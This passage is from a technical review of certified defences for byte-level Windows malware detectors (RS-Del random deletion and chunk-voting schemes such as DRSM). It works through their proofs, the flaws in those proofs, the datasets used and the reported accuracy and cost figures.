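A 5% threshold would cause many false alarms if the base classifier often misclassified fragments of harmless programs as malware. Huang and colleagues therefore make the base classifier less likely to output "malicious" as they lower the vote threshold. The proof works for any ν.

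One formula in the paper's table needs a correction when the thresholds are unequal. For an attacker who can insert and delete but not substitute, the table always gives the radius for insertions. This is right for ν = 0.5, where insertions do more damage than deletions. But for a malicious file with a vote share of 80% and a threshold of 5%, the formula gives 553 bytes, although an attacker could remove every malicious vote by deleting as few as 322 bytes, if all those votes came from copies that contained at least one of the deleted bytes. The correct radius is the smaller of the radii for insertions alone and deletions alone, which here is the deletion radius of 310 bytes. The radius for all three kinds of edits does not have this problem.

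### The ceiling, and what 4,000 copies cost

As with masking, the radius has a ceiling that no base classifier can raise. If every copy gets the right label, μ is 1 and the condition becomes *p*ʳ ≥ ν, so the radius is at most

log ν / log *p*.

With ν = 0.5, the limits are within one byte of those for masking a 200,000-byte file at the same rates, and the formula does not include the file's length. Using a sample of 4,000 copies again lowers the limit by one byte at 99.5% deletion.

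Sampling error matters more when the threshold is low, because the formula adds the gap between a unanimous vote and its lower confidence bound, about 0.00075, to ν. This gap is negligible next to a threshold of 0.5 but not next to one of 0.01. Sampling error reduces the best radius for a malicious file from 597 to 594 bytes with a 5% threshold, and from 918 to 904 bytes with a 1% threshold.

For an attacker who only deletes, the formula puts no upper limit on the number of deletions it can certify, so the limit comes from the sample size. A unanimous vote among 4,000 copies certifies 1,297 deletions at *p* = 0.995, and 40,000 copies would certify 1,756. Each tenfold increase in copies adds about 459 bytes. The true vote share is very unlikely to be exactly 1, because that would require the base classifier to call an empty file malicious. Random deletion can remove every byte, though the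 chance is only about 1 in 10⁴³⁵ for a file of 200,000 bytes.

### Almost the same condition as masking

Under masking, the vote share after *r* substitutions is at least μ − 1 plus the probability that all *r* altered bytes are hidden in a copy. The bound for RS-Del has the same form. The only difference is that masking hides a fixed number of bytes, while RS-Del deletes or keeps each byte independently.

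This makes hardly any difference in practice. For 100 altered bytes in a file of 200,000, the probability of hiding them all is 0.6057 when masking leaves 1,000 bytes visible and 0.6058 when deletion removes each byte with probability 0.995. Huang and colleagues prove that deletion is never worse in this respect when both methods have the same rate and vote share. They credit the result to Scholten and colleagues, who first proved it for a related method. Deletion has the advantage because masking hides a fixed number of bytes, so each altered byte it hides makes it slightly less likely to hide the next.

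RS-Del extends the certificate from substitutions to cover insertions and deletions as well, without reducing the radius. Substitutions are the worst case, so a certificate that holds for *r* substitutions also holds for *r* insertions or deletions.

The equal vote share is an assumption, though. Deletion removes information about where each surviving byte was in the file, which masking preserves. A base classifier that relies on positions, for example to recognise a header field, might therefore do worse after deletion, but it also no longer has to process long stretches of mask symbols. Which effect is stronger depends on the data and the model, and can't be determined from the proof.

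### Whether the bound could be sharper

Huang and colleagues describe their bound as loose and have no proof that it is the best possible, but in some cases it cannot be improved. Suppose all the words in a message are different and an attacker replaces one of them with a word that does not occur elsewhere in the message. A base classifier could answer "spam" whenever it sees the old word, "not spam" whenever it sees the new one, and give the same answer for all other copies. The spam vote then falls by exactly 1 − *p*, the largest drop the bound allows.

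The bound is looser when elements repeat. If an attacker inserts one more zero into a program's run of 10,000 zeros, which could be padding, the bound allows the vote share to fall by up to half a percentage point at *p* = 0.995. But the base classifier cannot distinguish the new zero from the old ones, so the insertion only shifts the number of surviving zeros, about 50 either way, very slightly upward on average. This can move the vote share by at most 0.03 percentage points. The proof does not account for this because it matches deletion patterns one to one and never adds up the many patterns that lead to the same copy.

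Indirect evidence suggests that the loss is small for substitutions. The certificate for masking is tight, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments RS-Del certified at least as many files as masking did at the same radius. They infer that their bound is tight or nearly tight in practice. But the comparison involves two separately trained classifiers, so a better base classifier could have made up for a looser bound in RS-Del. The comparison also does not test insertions or deletions.

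### Deleting whole instructions

The proof never uses the fact that the elements are bytes. They can also be larger units, provided that the certificate counts edits in the same units. For programs, Huang and colleagues use Ghidra, a tool from the US National Security Agency that translates machine code into readable instructions. Their example contains these three instructions, which together take up six bytes:

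| Bytes | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 85 | push ebp |
| 139 236 | mov ebp, esp |
| 131 236 92 | sub esp, 5Ch |

Byte-level deletion might remove the 236 from the second instruction and leave the 139, which means something else on its own. Instruction-level deletion keeps or removes each instruction as a whole. Bytes outside any instruction, such as those in the example's file header, remain separate elements.

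The formulas are unchanged, but the radius now counts instructions. Replacing the third instruction with a different one counts as one edit instead of up to three. At 99.5% deletion the radius is still at most 138, but an Intel instruction can be up to 15 bytes, so 138 edits could in principle replace about 2,000 bytes of code. The base classifier also receives complete instructions, which rarely stay intact when bytes are deleted one at a time.

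Huang and colleagues argue that this certificate is stronger than one with the same radius in bytes. That is true if the disassembler splits the attacked file into the same instructions as the original, except for those the attacker edited. But Intel instructions vary in length, so changing one byte can alter where its instruction ends and how the disassembler decodes the bytes that follow. A single byte edit may then count as several instruction edits, so an instruction-level radius of 138 does not necessarily cover 138 arbitrary byte edits.

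## Random deletion applied to a Windows malware detector

In practice, the size of RS-Del's certificates depends on how consistently a classifier labels programs with most of their bytes missing. Huang and colleagues measured this with MalConv on two collections of Windows programs.

### The programs and the set-up

The first collection, Sleipnir2, has 69,524 programs, about half of them malicious. The malware comes from VirusShare, a public repository. No similar repository exists for harmless programs, so Huang and colleagues installed more than 300 software packages on a Windows 7 virtual machine and collected its program files, which they assumed were harmless.

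The second collection, VTFeed, has 278,316 programs, again about half malicious. They come from files submitted over two weeks in 2020 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. A file counts as malicious if at least 40 of 68 products flagged it, and as harmless if none did. The collection leaves out files in between, which probably include the hardest cases.

The researchers randomly set aside 13,904 programs from Sleipnir2 and 27,832 from VTFeed for testing. VTFeed's terms of use prevented them from using it on their computing cluster, so they ran most experiments on Sleipnir2 and tried only two deletion rates on VTFeed.

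Every file was cut off at two megabytes, and a separate MalConv was trained for each deletion rate on copies with randomly deleted bytes. Each model's threshold was then set so that 0.5% of the harmless test files raised a false alarm. Because the threshold was chosen using the test files, the false alarm rate on new files could be different. Each prediction used 1,000 copies of the file, and each certificate used another 4,000.

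### Accuracy and certified radius

| Collection | Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Abstentions | Median certified radius, in bytes | Median radius as share of file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none (plain MalConv) | 98.9% | – | – | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 0.2% | 6 | 0.002% |
| Sleipnir2 | 95% | 97.8% | 0.0% | 13 | 0.005% |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 0.1% | 22 | 0.009% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 0.1% | 68 | 0.026% |
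| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 0.2% | 137 | 0.056% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 3.4% | 688 | 0.227% |
| VTFeed | none (plain MalConv) | 98.9% | – | – | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 0.9% | 22 | 0.005% |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 0.8% | 68 | 0.012% |

On Sleipnir2, deletion rates up to 99.5% enlarge the certified radius with little loss of accuracy. At 99.5%, certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes is 91%, the paper's main result. The median certified radius is 137 bytes and the maximum possible is 138, so a better classifier could increase the median by at most one byte.

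Accuracy drops sharply at 99.9% deletion, which may be partly because of how Huang and colleagues trained the classifier. To keep training stable, they left at least 500 bytes in every training copy. The radii in the table imply that a typical Sleipnir2 program has about 250,000 bytes, so a test copy at this rate has only about 250, half the training minimum.

The accuracy figures also don't show the increase in missed malware. Plain MalConv misses 1.8% of the malicious programs in the Sleipnir2 test set (about 124 of 6,905), while RS-Del at 99.5% deletion misses 6.8% (about 470).

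The results on VTFeed are much worse. In Huang and colleagues' table, accuracy at 99% deletion is 12 points below plain MalConv's. They write that the drop is at most 7%, which is true only at 97% deletion. With false alarms held at 0.5%, nearly all of the errors must be missed malware, so at 99% deletion the detector misses roughly a quarter of the malicious programs, while plain MalConv misses less than 2%. They report no VTFeed result for 99.5% deletion, so the evidence that a detector can combine a radius of 137 bytes with high accuracy comes from Sleipnir2 alone.

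### Shifting protection to malware

Huang and colleagues also tried lower vote thresholds for flagging a file, while keeping false alarms at 0.5%. These are the results for Sleipnir2 at 99.5% deletion:

| Share of copies needed to flag a file | Malware missed | Median radius, malicious files | Highest possible | Median radius, harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 | 138 | 137 |
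| 10% | 6.8% | 455 | 459 | 20 |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 | 597 | 10 |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 | 918 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 | 1,057 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold enlarges the radius for malware with almost no loss in detection, but the radius stops growing at a threshold of about 1%. At that point, the base classifier must flag so few harmless fragments that it also misses more fragments of malware. The formula for the radius implies that the median malicious file gets about 99.5% of the votes at the 5% threshold, 96% at 1% and 93% at 0.5%.

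The 5% threshold looks like the best choice of the five. Lowering it to 1% adds only four bytes to the radius for malware and cuts the radius for harmless files from ten bytes to one.

### Deleting whole instructions

On Sleipnir2, RS-Del gets almost the same results when it deletes whole machine instructions as when it deletes single bytes. At 99.5% deletion, deleting instructions gives an accuracy of 96.8% and a median radius of 137 elements, where an element is either an instruction or a single byte outside any instruction. At 99.9%, accuracy is 86.1%, compared with 83.7% for single bytes, and the detector abstains on 0.2% of the files instead of 3.4%.

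The instruction-level certificate can cover more than 137 bytes, but its median radius is 0.059% of a file's elements, barely above the 0.056% for the byte-level certificate. This percentage would be much higher if the disassembler had grouped most of each file into multi-byte instructions, because files would then have far fewer elements. Most elements in a typical file therefore seem to be single bytes, for which the instruction-level certificate covers no more than the byte-level one.

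### Deletion compared with masking

Huang and colleagues also trained masked versions of MalConv on Sleipnir2. When the same share of bytes was deleted or masked, deletion had the higher certified accuracy at every radius. The two certificates give almost identical radii for the same vote share, so deletion's advantage must come mainly from better base classifiers.

Masked copies are harder to learn from than copies with bytes deleted. At a rate of 99.5%, masking leaves the 1,250 visible bytes of a 250,000-byte program scattered over its full length, while deletion packs them into two or three of MalConv's 500-byte windows. Mask symbols also dominated the updates to MalConv's byte embeddings, and Huang and colleagues had to cap these updates to make training work properly. Even then, at a rate of 95%, training took about 90 passes through the data to converge, compared with 50 for deletion.

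The reported training times are inconsistent about how much faster deletion is than masking. On a desktop computer, one pass at a rate of 90% took 354 seconds with deletion and 1,692 with masking. On the cluster, 100 passes at 95% took 39 hours with deletion and 40 with masking.

Ponte and colleagues retrained these detectors on about 600,000 programs from EMBER, a public malware collection, and found a much larger difference. Training took 2.9 hours with deletion, 19.5 hours for plain MalConv and 146 hours with masking. Deletion also had a higher F1 score than masking, 0.96 compared with 0.92, though plain MalConv scored 0.99. F1 combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct.

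### Why half a percent of a file can be enough

Huang and colleagues suggest several reasons why the detector still works when each copy contains so little of the file, but did not test them.

At 99.5% deletion, 1,000 copies together contain about 99.3% of the file's bytes, but at 99.9% deletion they contain only about 63%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the vote as a whole draws on almost the entire file at 99.9% deletion, and the second figure is too low to support this.

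The votes are too one-sided for this to be the main reason. A radius of 128 bytes requires at least 97.4% of a file's copies to get the same label, and 91% of the test files reach that radius with the correct label. The model would therefore classify a single random copy correctly at least 88% of the time. Measuring accuracy with one, ten and 100 copies would show how much voting improves it. When Raff and colleagues trained models on random contiguous pieces of programs, averaging the results for several pieces of a file did not improve accuracy.

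Another possibility is that the useful signals survive deletion. Huang and colleagues mention file size and byte frequencies, and a copy preserves both fairly well. The length of a 1,250-byte copy typically indicates the size of the original to within about 3%. If 20% of the program's bytes are zeros, roughly 19% to 21% of the copy's bytes are too.

Byte frequencies alone are a weak signal on some data. *Mind the Gap* (2020) reports 68.1% accuracy on EMBER for a classifier that uses only byte counts. The same classifier might do better on Sleipnir2, and training it there would show how much of RS-Del's accuracy byte counts can explain. Shuffling the bytes within each copy before training and testing would show whether their order matters.

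Signals may also be repeated within a file, so that if deletion removes one copy, another remains. If they were repeated throughout each program, a contiguous piece should work about as well as the same number of scattered bytes. Raff and colleagues' models that classified contiguous pieces of 500 to 10,000 bytes reached up to 95% accuracy, but often only 65–80% on new data. This suggests that bytes sampled from across the file are more informative, although their programs came from a different source and may have been harder to classify. Training on both kinds of sample from Sleipnir2 would be a fairer test.

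Finally, the data may be easy to classify. All the harmless programs in Sleipnir2 come from one Windows installation, while the malware comes from a public repository. Raff and colleagues warn that models trained on such data learn to recognise whether a program comes from Microsoft rather than whether it is benign, and then fail on programs from other sources.

The VTFeed results support this explanation. Plain MalConv scores 98.9% on both collections, so they look equally easy without deletion. With 99% of the bytes deleted, accuracy is 98.1% on Sleipnir2 and 86.9% on VTFeed, where both classes come from the same feed. Sleipnir2 seems to contain more signals than VTFeed that separate the classes and survive heavy deletion.

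Even VTFeed may be easier than real use, because a random split can put closely related malware in both the training and test sets. Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, built splits in which no malware family appears in both sets. MalConv's accuracy was 91% on an ordinary split but 86%, 64% and 45% on the easy, medium and hard versions. They chose the families in the hard version because a model trained on one detects few of the others, so 45% is not an estimate of accuracy on new malware in general. Certifying RS-Del on such splits would show whether the signals that survive deletion also help detect unfamiliar families.

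Ponte and colleagues tested how well the detectors work on newer programs by training on programs from 2017 or earlier and testing on programs dated 2019 to 2022. The average F1 score on the later programs was 0.53 with deletion and 0.52 for plain MalConv. Deletion did not make ageing worse, but neither detector would be much use on the newer files. Ponte and colleagues do not report how many of these files RS-Del could certify, because certificates need roughly 4,000 copies per file, which was more computation than they could manage.

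### The cost of certifying

These are the computing times for the complete test sets, added up over all the machines used, each with one graphics processor:

| Test set | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | plain MalConv, prediction only | 5 minutes |
| Sleipnir2 | 95% of bytes deleted | 65 hours |
| Sleipnir2 | 95% of instructions deleted | 140 hours |
| Sleipnir2 | 95% of bytes masked | 210 hours |
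| VTFeed | plain MalConv, prediction only | 4 minutes |
| VTFeed | 97% of bytes deleted | 500 hours |

Certifying one Sleipnir2 program takes about 17 seconds on average, nearly 800 times as long as a plain prediction. A VTFeed program takes about 65 seconds. At the Sleipnir2 speed, certifying every program on a machine with 20,000 of them would take a graphics processor almost four days.

Making the copies faster could probably save much of this time. For a one-megabyte file at 99% deletion, making 1,000 copies took 8.8 seconds and classifying them took 0.04 seconds. Huang and colleagues made the copies one after another on the CPU, and they note that making them in parallel or on the GPU may be faster.

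### What 128 bytes means

A radius of 128 bytes is tiny compared with a typical program, but many conventional detection rules depend on fewer bytes than that. YARA is a widely used tool that searches files for patterns written by analysts. Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of YARA rules on a sample of VTFeed programs and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. They conclude that an attacker could evade most of the rules by editing fewer than 128 bytes. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in 11 antivirus products, whose verdicts on 93% of malware samples depended on fewer than 20 critical bytes.

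A certified radius of 128 bytes therefore covers edits that would defeat most YARA rules. But the YARA figure measures how fragile the rules are, and is only weak evidence of how many bytes an attacker would change to evade RS-Del. Some published attacks edit only the file's headers and change at most 128 bytes, while others change thousands or millions.

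## Voting over chunks of a file

Malware authors often put all their changes in one place, for example by appending a block of harmless-looking data. Even a small block of this kind is too large for a 137-byte certificate to cover. Chunk voting covers far larger blocks because each contiguous piece of the file gets its own vote, and a block of changes can affect only the votes of the pieces it touches.

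### From image patches to files

Levine and Feizi (2020) developed this method in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* to protect image classifiers from patches, such as a sticker on a stop sign. The attacker can change every pixel in an *m* × *m* square anywhere in the image. Levine and Feizi's earlier method, randomized ablation, covers such a patch by treating it as *m*² separate changes, but does not use the fact that the pixels are adjacent.

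Suppose the image is 8 × 8 pixels, the patch is 3 × 3, and each masked copy shows four pixels. If the four pixels are scattered at random, at least one lies in the patch in 46% of the copies. If they form a 2 × 2 block, the block overlaps the patch in only 16 of its 64 positions, or 25%. With blocks, the attacker influences fewer votes, and the base classifier receives a connected piece of the image instead of isolated pixels.

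Vertical strips worked even better than blocks. On CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide, the best strips were four pixels wide. A patch five pixels wide touches 8 of the 32 possible strips. As in the margin condition for masking, the lead must exceed twice the number of votes the attack can change, so the lead here must exceed 16 votes.

Because there are only 32 strips, the classifier can count every vote. Randomized ablation had to sample votes, since its best setting on MNIST allowed about 4 × 10⁷³ selections of pixels. The strip method certified 50.4% of CIFAR-10 validation images with sampling and 57.4% with a full count.

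The final version certified 57.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images against 5 × 5 patches, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. On ImageNet it certified 13.9% against 42 × 42 patches, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%.

Levine and Feizi also let the base classifier abstain when a strip contains nothing useful. Many strips of an MNIST digit are completely black, and abstaining raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22% to 53%. It made little difference on CIFAR-10, where every strip shows something. Program files resemble MNIST because they can contain long stretches of zeros.

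### The bound for one block of bytes

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to Windows programs, with MalConv as the base classifier. It truncates or zero-pads each file to two megabytes, then divides it into equal, non-overlapping windows. MalConv classifies each window, and a tied vote counts as malware.

Let *w* be the width of a window and *p* the length of the block that the attacker overwrites. The block touches at most

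Δ = ⌈*p* / *w*⌉ + 1

windows, where the brackets mean rounding up. A block that starts at a window boundary touches ⌈*p* / *w*⌉ windows, and one that starts elsewhere may run over into one more. This count is exact unless *p* is one more than a multiple of *w*, in which case it is one too high. A single byte, for example, lies in one window, but the formula gives two.

In the worst case, all Δ votes change sides, and each change reduces the lead by two. The verdict is therefore safe if the lead is greater than 2Δ. For a malicious verdict, a lead of exactly 2Δ is enough because ties count as malware.

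If a file is split into 20 windows of 100,000 bytes each and 17 of them look malicious, an attacker who overwrites 500,000 contiguous bytes, a quarter of the file, touches at most six windows. At worst, the vote goes from 17–3 to 11–9, and the file still counts as malware.

Levine and Feizi's strips start at every possible position and overlap. Doing the same here would take two million votes instead of 20 and gain nothing in this example, because the attacker's block would touch 599,999 of the two million windows, the same 30% as six out of 20 chunks.

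### Seven bytes in seven windows

The proof assumes that changing even one byte in a window can reverse its vote. An attacker who overwrites one byte in each of seven malicious windows could therefore turn the same 17–3 vote into a 10–10 tie. DRSM treats a tie as malicious, so the attacker would need to change an eighth byte to make the file look harmless. The certificate therefore covers only seven scattered bytes, compared with half a million adjacent ones.

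The table shows the most that a certificate can cover for a malicious file of two million bytes if all windows vote "malicious".

| Window width, in bytes | Windows | Longest contiguous block | Most scattered bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 4 | 500,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 900,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 990,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 999,000 | 1,000 |

The contiguous budget cannot exceed half the file, and with 20 windows it is already close to that limit. The scattered budget is half the number of windows, so using more, narrower windows raises it, as long as the base classifier can still recognise malware from pieces that small.

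With wide windows, a certificate that covers a long contiguous edit covers very few scattered edits. RS-Del, by contrast, covers up to 137 edits anywhere in the file, but not a contiguous block of 138 edited bytes.

Changing one byte in 100,000 would probably not reverse most of MalConv's votes in practice, so these detectors may withstand more scattered changes than the proof covers. But an attacker could change more than one byte per window. Saha and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to change every window. They note that such an attacker would need to know the window size and find bytes in each window that can change without breaking the program, which they consider difficult but feasible.

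### DRSM's data and results

Saha and colleagues took a MalConv model pretrained on EMBER and trained it further on VTFeed and a new dataset called PACE. PACE contains about 15,500 harmless programs from free download sites, roughly half of them from SourceForge, and an equal number of malicious programs from VirusShare, all dating from August 2022. Copyright prevents them from republishing the harmless programs, so they publish the download links and a fingerprint of each file.

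Saha and colleagues found that older collections do not represent harmless software well. A MalConv trained on EMBER and VTFeed correctly classified 98.9% of VTFeed's test files but flagged 12.2% of PACE's harmless programs as malware. They suggest that harmless software changes over time. But VTFeed and PACE also come from different sources, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of source.

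All test files come from PACE. Its harmless and malicious programs have different origins, as in Sleipnir2, so a classifier may again learn to recognise where a file comes from.

Plain MalConv reached 98.61% accuracy on the test files, and DRSM with four windows reached 98.18%. The next table gives certified accuracy for four patch sizes, calculated from the number of windows each patch can touch. A kilobyte (KB) here is 1,024 bytes.

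| Windows | Width | Clean accuracy | 80 KB patch | 250 KB patch | 500 KB patch | 750 KB patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 0% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% | 40.9% | 18.9% | 3.7% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.9% | 46.2% | 32.9% | 24.2% | 4.3% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.2% | 31.8% | 17.0% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 102 KB | 91.2% | 52.7% | 38.8% | 21.8% | 6.7% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% | 45.1% | 21.3% | 8.5% |

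The highest certified accuracy is 53.97%, with 24 windows and patches of up to 85 KB. In their main text, Saha and colleagues report certified accuracy of 37% to 64% for a 200 KB patch, but their detailed results for the test files show 12% to 47%.

Clean accuracy falls as the windows get narrower because, according to Saha and colleagues, a small window is less likely to contain enough signs of malware. Certified accuracy for an 80 KB patch nevertheless rises, and the length of the files is a likely reason.

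Many programs are much shorter than two megabytes, so their last windows contain only padding. Saha and colleagues found that the model labels such windows more or less at random, and they exclude them from the vote. A program of 200,000 bytes fills only two of 20 windows. If the other 18 were counted, they would all get the same label, because they contain the same zeros, and would decide the result.

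But leaving them out gives a short file few votes. A patch of more than one byte can touch two windows, so the lead must be at least four votes. A malicious file needs at least four windows of real content to reach that, and a harmless one needs five because ties go against it. A malicious file must therefore be longer than 256 KB with 24 windows, 768 KB with 8 windows and 1.5 MB with 4 windows. The 4-window version can never certify a harmless file, so its 12.2% must all be malware.

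A typical program in Sleipnir2 has about 250,000 bytes, which would be too short for all six versions. If PACE has many files of that size, their length explains much of the gap between 90% clean accuracy and 54% certified accuracy.

### One inserted byte moves every later window

Saha and colleagues say that their certificate covers an attacker who overwrites, appends or inserts bytes in one contiguous stretch. The claim holds for overwriting and appending. Appended bytes can change the last window with real content and bring some padding windows into the vote, but they affect at most Δ windows in total. Anything past two megabytes is cut off.

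It does not hold for inserting. This is what happens to windows of three bytes when an attacker inserts a 7 at the front:

```
before:   10 20 30 | 40 50 60 | 70 80 90
after:     7 10 20 | 30 40 50 | 60 70 80 | 90
```

In the file of 20 windows, one byte inserted at the start changes the content of all 20, but the proof allows for only two changed windows. A classifier would probably still classify most of the shifted windows correctly, but nothing guarantees it.

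In a 2023 preprint of *DRSM*, Saha, Wang and colleagues classed an attack that lengthens the DOS header as fully within the limits of their certificate. The 2024 version classes it as only partly within them and notes that the added bytes shift the later windows. This shift may explain why the attack succeeded against DRSM more often than the other attacks they tried. As a remedy, they suggest separating the file into its sections and training a classifier for each.

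### Lining up the sections

Gibert, Zizzo and Le certified a chunk-voting detector against overwritten and appended blocks in 2023. The extended version, *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, is also meant to cover insertions. It uses much smaller chunks, of 512 to 4,096 bytes, and trains the base classifier on a randomly placed chunk from each file.

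Before cutting up a file, the detector adds zeros after the headers and after each section until their lengths are multiples of the chunk size. Each section then starts at a chunk boundary. Here the chunk size is three, the first section contains the bytes 10 to 50 and the second contains 60 to 90:

```
original:                   10 20 30 | 40 50  0 | 60 70 80 | 90  0  0
new section in between:     10 20 30 | 40 50  0 |  7  7  7 |  7  0  0 | 60 70 80 | 90  0  0
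first section lengthened:   10 20 30 | 40 50  7 |  7  0  0 | 60 70 80 | 90  0  0
```

The second row has a new four-byte section, which adds two chunks and leaves the original four unchanged. Without the padding, the added bytes would have shifted the second section's content to different positions within its chunks.

Adding a chunk can shrink the malicious side's lead by only one vote, because it can add a "harmless" vote but can't remove a "malicious" one. Changing a chunk can do both, which shrinks the lead by two. Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues therefore require a lead of only Δ votes for insertions, compared with 2Δ for overwritten blocks. As before, Δ is the length of the block divided by the chunk size, rounded up, plus one.

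Voting over chunks can tolerate insertions up to about the length of the file. If 400 chunks of a program vote "malicious", an attacker needs to insert more than 400 "harmless" chunks to outvote them. Overwriting just over 200 of the existing chunks would also be enough.

### Where the insertion proof falls short

The published condition requires a lead that is slightly too small. In the third row of the example, the attacker adds two bytes to the first section. One byte changes an existing chunk, which can reduce the lead by two votes, and the other starts a new chunk, which can reduce it by one more. Yet the formula gives Δ = 2. If the original vote is 3–1 for "malicious" and the changed chunk voted "malicious", the lead of two satisfies the condition, but the vote after the attack can be 2–3. Requiring a lead of Δ + 1 fixes this.

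The proof also leaves out the headers. An attacker who adds or lengthens a section usually has to record this in the headers, which changes one or more chunks at the start of the file. Each of those changed chunks can reduce the lead by two more votes. If the changes fall in two header chunks, the lead needed to withstand a new section is up to three votes more than the published condition requires.

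These corrections hardly matter for a program of 200,000 bytes, which has about 390 chunks of 512 bytes. Three votes are less than 1% of the total, and in the published results, enlarging the insertion from 1% to 2% of the file lowers certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The corrections matter more for files with only a few chunks.

A more serious problem is that the padding depends on the attacker's own file, because the detector must read the section table to find where each section ends. If overwriting an entry in that table makes the detector move a boundary, the padding moves too, and the content of every later chunk can shift. One overwritten byte could in principle change far more chunks than either condition allows for.

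The condition for overwritten blocks therefore holds for any block if the detector splits the raw file into chunks. If the detector pads the sections, the condition holds only for blocks that don't move the section boundaries. Certifying the same detector against both kinds of attack would require either a bound on how far a changed table can move the chunks or a way to find the boundaries without relying on the table.

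Reading the table correctly is also harder than it sounds, because different tools don't always read PE files the same way. If the detector and Windows locate the end of a section differently, the detector may pad in the wrong place. One of the attacks that Saha and colleagues tried builds on research by Nisi and colleagues into these discrepancies.

The proof covers only bytes added at the end of a section, between sections, in new sections or at the end of the file. It does not cover a byte inserted in the middle of a section, because that still shifts the rest of the section. Such an insertion is harder for the attacker, since code refers to other parts of the program by position, but RS-Del's certificate covers it. RS-Del also does not need to parse the file when it deletes single bytes.

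### Results on BODMAS

Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues tested chunk voting on BODMAS, a collection of programs from August 2019 to September 2020. They kept files of up to one megabyte, which left 39,360 harmless and 37,742 malicious programs. They used the most recent programs for testing, which is more realistic than a random split.

They used three base classifiers: MalConv, MalConvGCT and AvastConv. MalConvGCT adds a second network to MalConv that summarises the whole input and uses the summary to suppress parts of it. AvastConv applies four layers of filters that are shorter than MalConv's, 16 or 32 positions wide, and averages their responses, whereas MalConv takes the strongest.

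The table shows each network with the chunk size that gave the best certified accuracy for a block of 10% of the file. Block sizes are always percentages of the original file, and "inserted" includes appended bytes.

| | MalConv, 512-byte chunks | MalConvGCT, 1,024-byte chunks | AvastConv, 512-byte chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without voting | 97.0% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Clean accuracy with voting | 96.1% | 96.5% | 96.2% |
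| Certified, 1% overwritten | 95.4% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Certified, 10% overwritten | 93.5% | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| Certified, 20% overwritten | 88.2% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Certified, 40% overwritten | 62.5% | 65.8% | 61.6% |
| Certified, 50% overwritten | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Certified, 10% inserted | 94.9% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Certified, 20% inserted | 93.7% | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| Certified, 50% inserted | 85.6% | 87.5% | 85.5% |
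| Certified, 80% inserted | 65.1% | 69.4% | 64.4% |
| Certified, 100% inserted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Certified accuracy is about the same for an inserted block as for an overwritten block half its size, because each new chunk reduces the lead by half as much as an overwritten chunk does. The insertion figures are probably a little too high because they use the published condition.

These results look much better than DRSM's, but the two sets of results measure patch size differently. A 250 KB patch is longer than many programs, while 10% of a 100,000-byte program is only 10,000 bytes. The smaller chunks also help because they give even short files many votes.

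Larger chunks bring back the problem of short files. Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues give the example of a 10,000-byte program, which has only three chunks of 4,096 bytes. If a patch touches two of them and reverses both votes, the attacker wins the vote. With 4,096-byte chunks, MalConv's accuracy falls from 96.2% on unattacked files to a certified 92.0% for patches of 1%. With 512-byte chunks, it falls by less than one percentage point.

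The padding also creates an imbalance, because a section of 100 bytes gets a full vote even though most of its chunk is zeros. Headers get no more weight per chunk than images or text, though Saha and colleagues point out that headers generally matter more for classification. Unlike Levine and Feizi's image classifier, the BODMAS detector cannot abstain on an empty chunk.

A clean accuracy of 96% could still mean false alarms on several percent of harmless programs, well above the usual target, because the test set has roughly as many harmless as malicious files. AvastConv with 512-byte chunks also scored only 86.9% on the validation files, nine points lower than on the test files, and the researchers do not explain the gap.

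### Small chunks and scattered edits

Small chunks make chunk voting much less vulnerable to scattered changes. A 250,000-byte program has about 490 chunks of 512 bytes. If its verdict is certified against overwriting a block of 40% of the file, or 100,000 bytes, the verdict does not change when any 197 chunks are altered. The certificate therefore covers 197 single bytes scattered over the file, more than RS-Del's median of 137 on Sleipnir2. The guarantee is deterministic, but it covers only overwritten bytes and only if the section boundaries stay in place.

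Such certificates require an unusually one-sided vote. A certificate for 40% requires the model to classify at least 90% of the chunks correctly. With MalConv and 512-byte chunks, 62% of the test files met this threshold. This is surprising because many chunks of a malicious program contain nothing harmful. A chunk may hold part of an icon or library code that harmless programs also use, yet it carries the whole file's label in training.

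The votes may be one-sided because malware authors often compress or encrypt their programs, which can make most chunks of a file look similar. Another possible reason is that the test set contains close relatives of programs in the training set. Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues found that maps of the chunk scores look alike within a malware family, which fits this explanation. Raff and colleagues' models for contiguous pieces also did much worse on new data. Splitting the data by malware family, as Patel and colleagues did, would show how much of the one-sidedness remains without those relatives.

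### Cost and other ways of cutting

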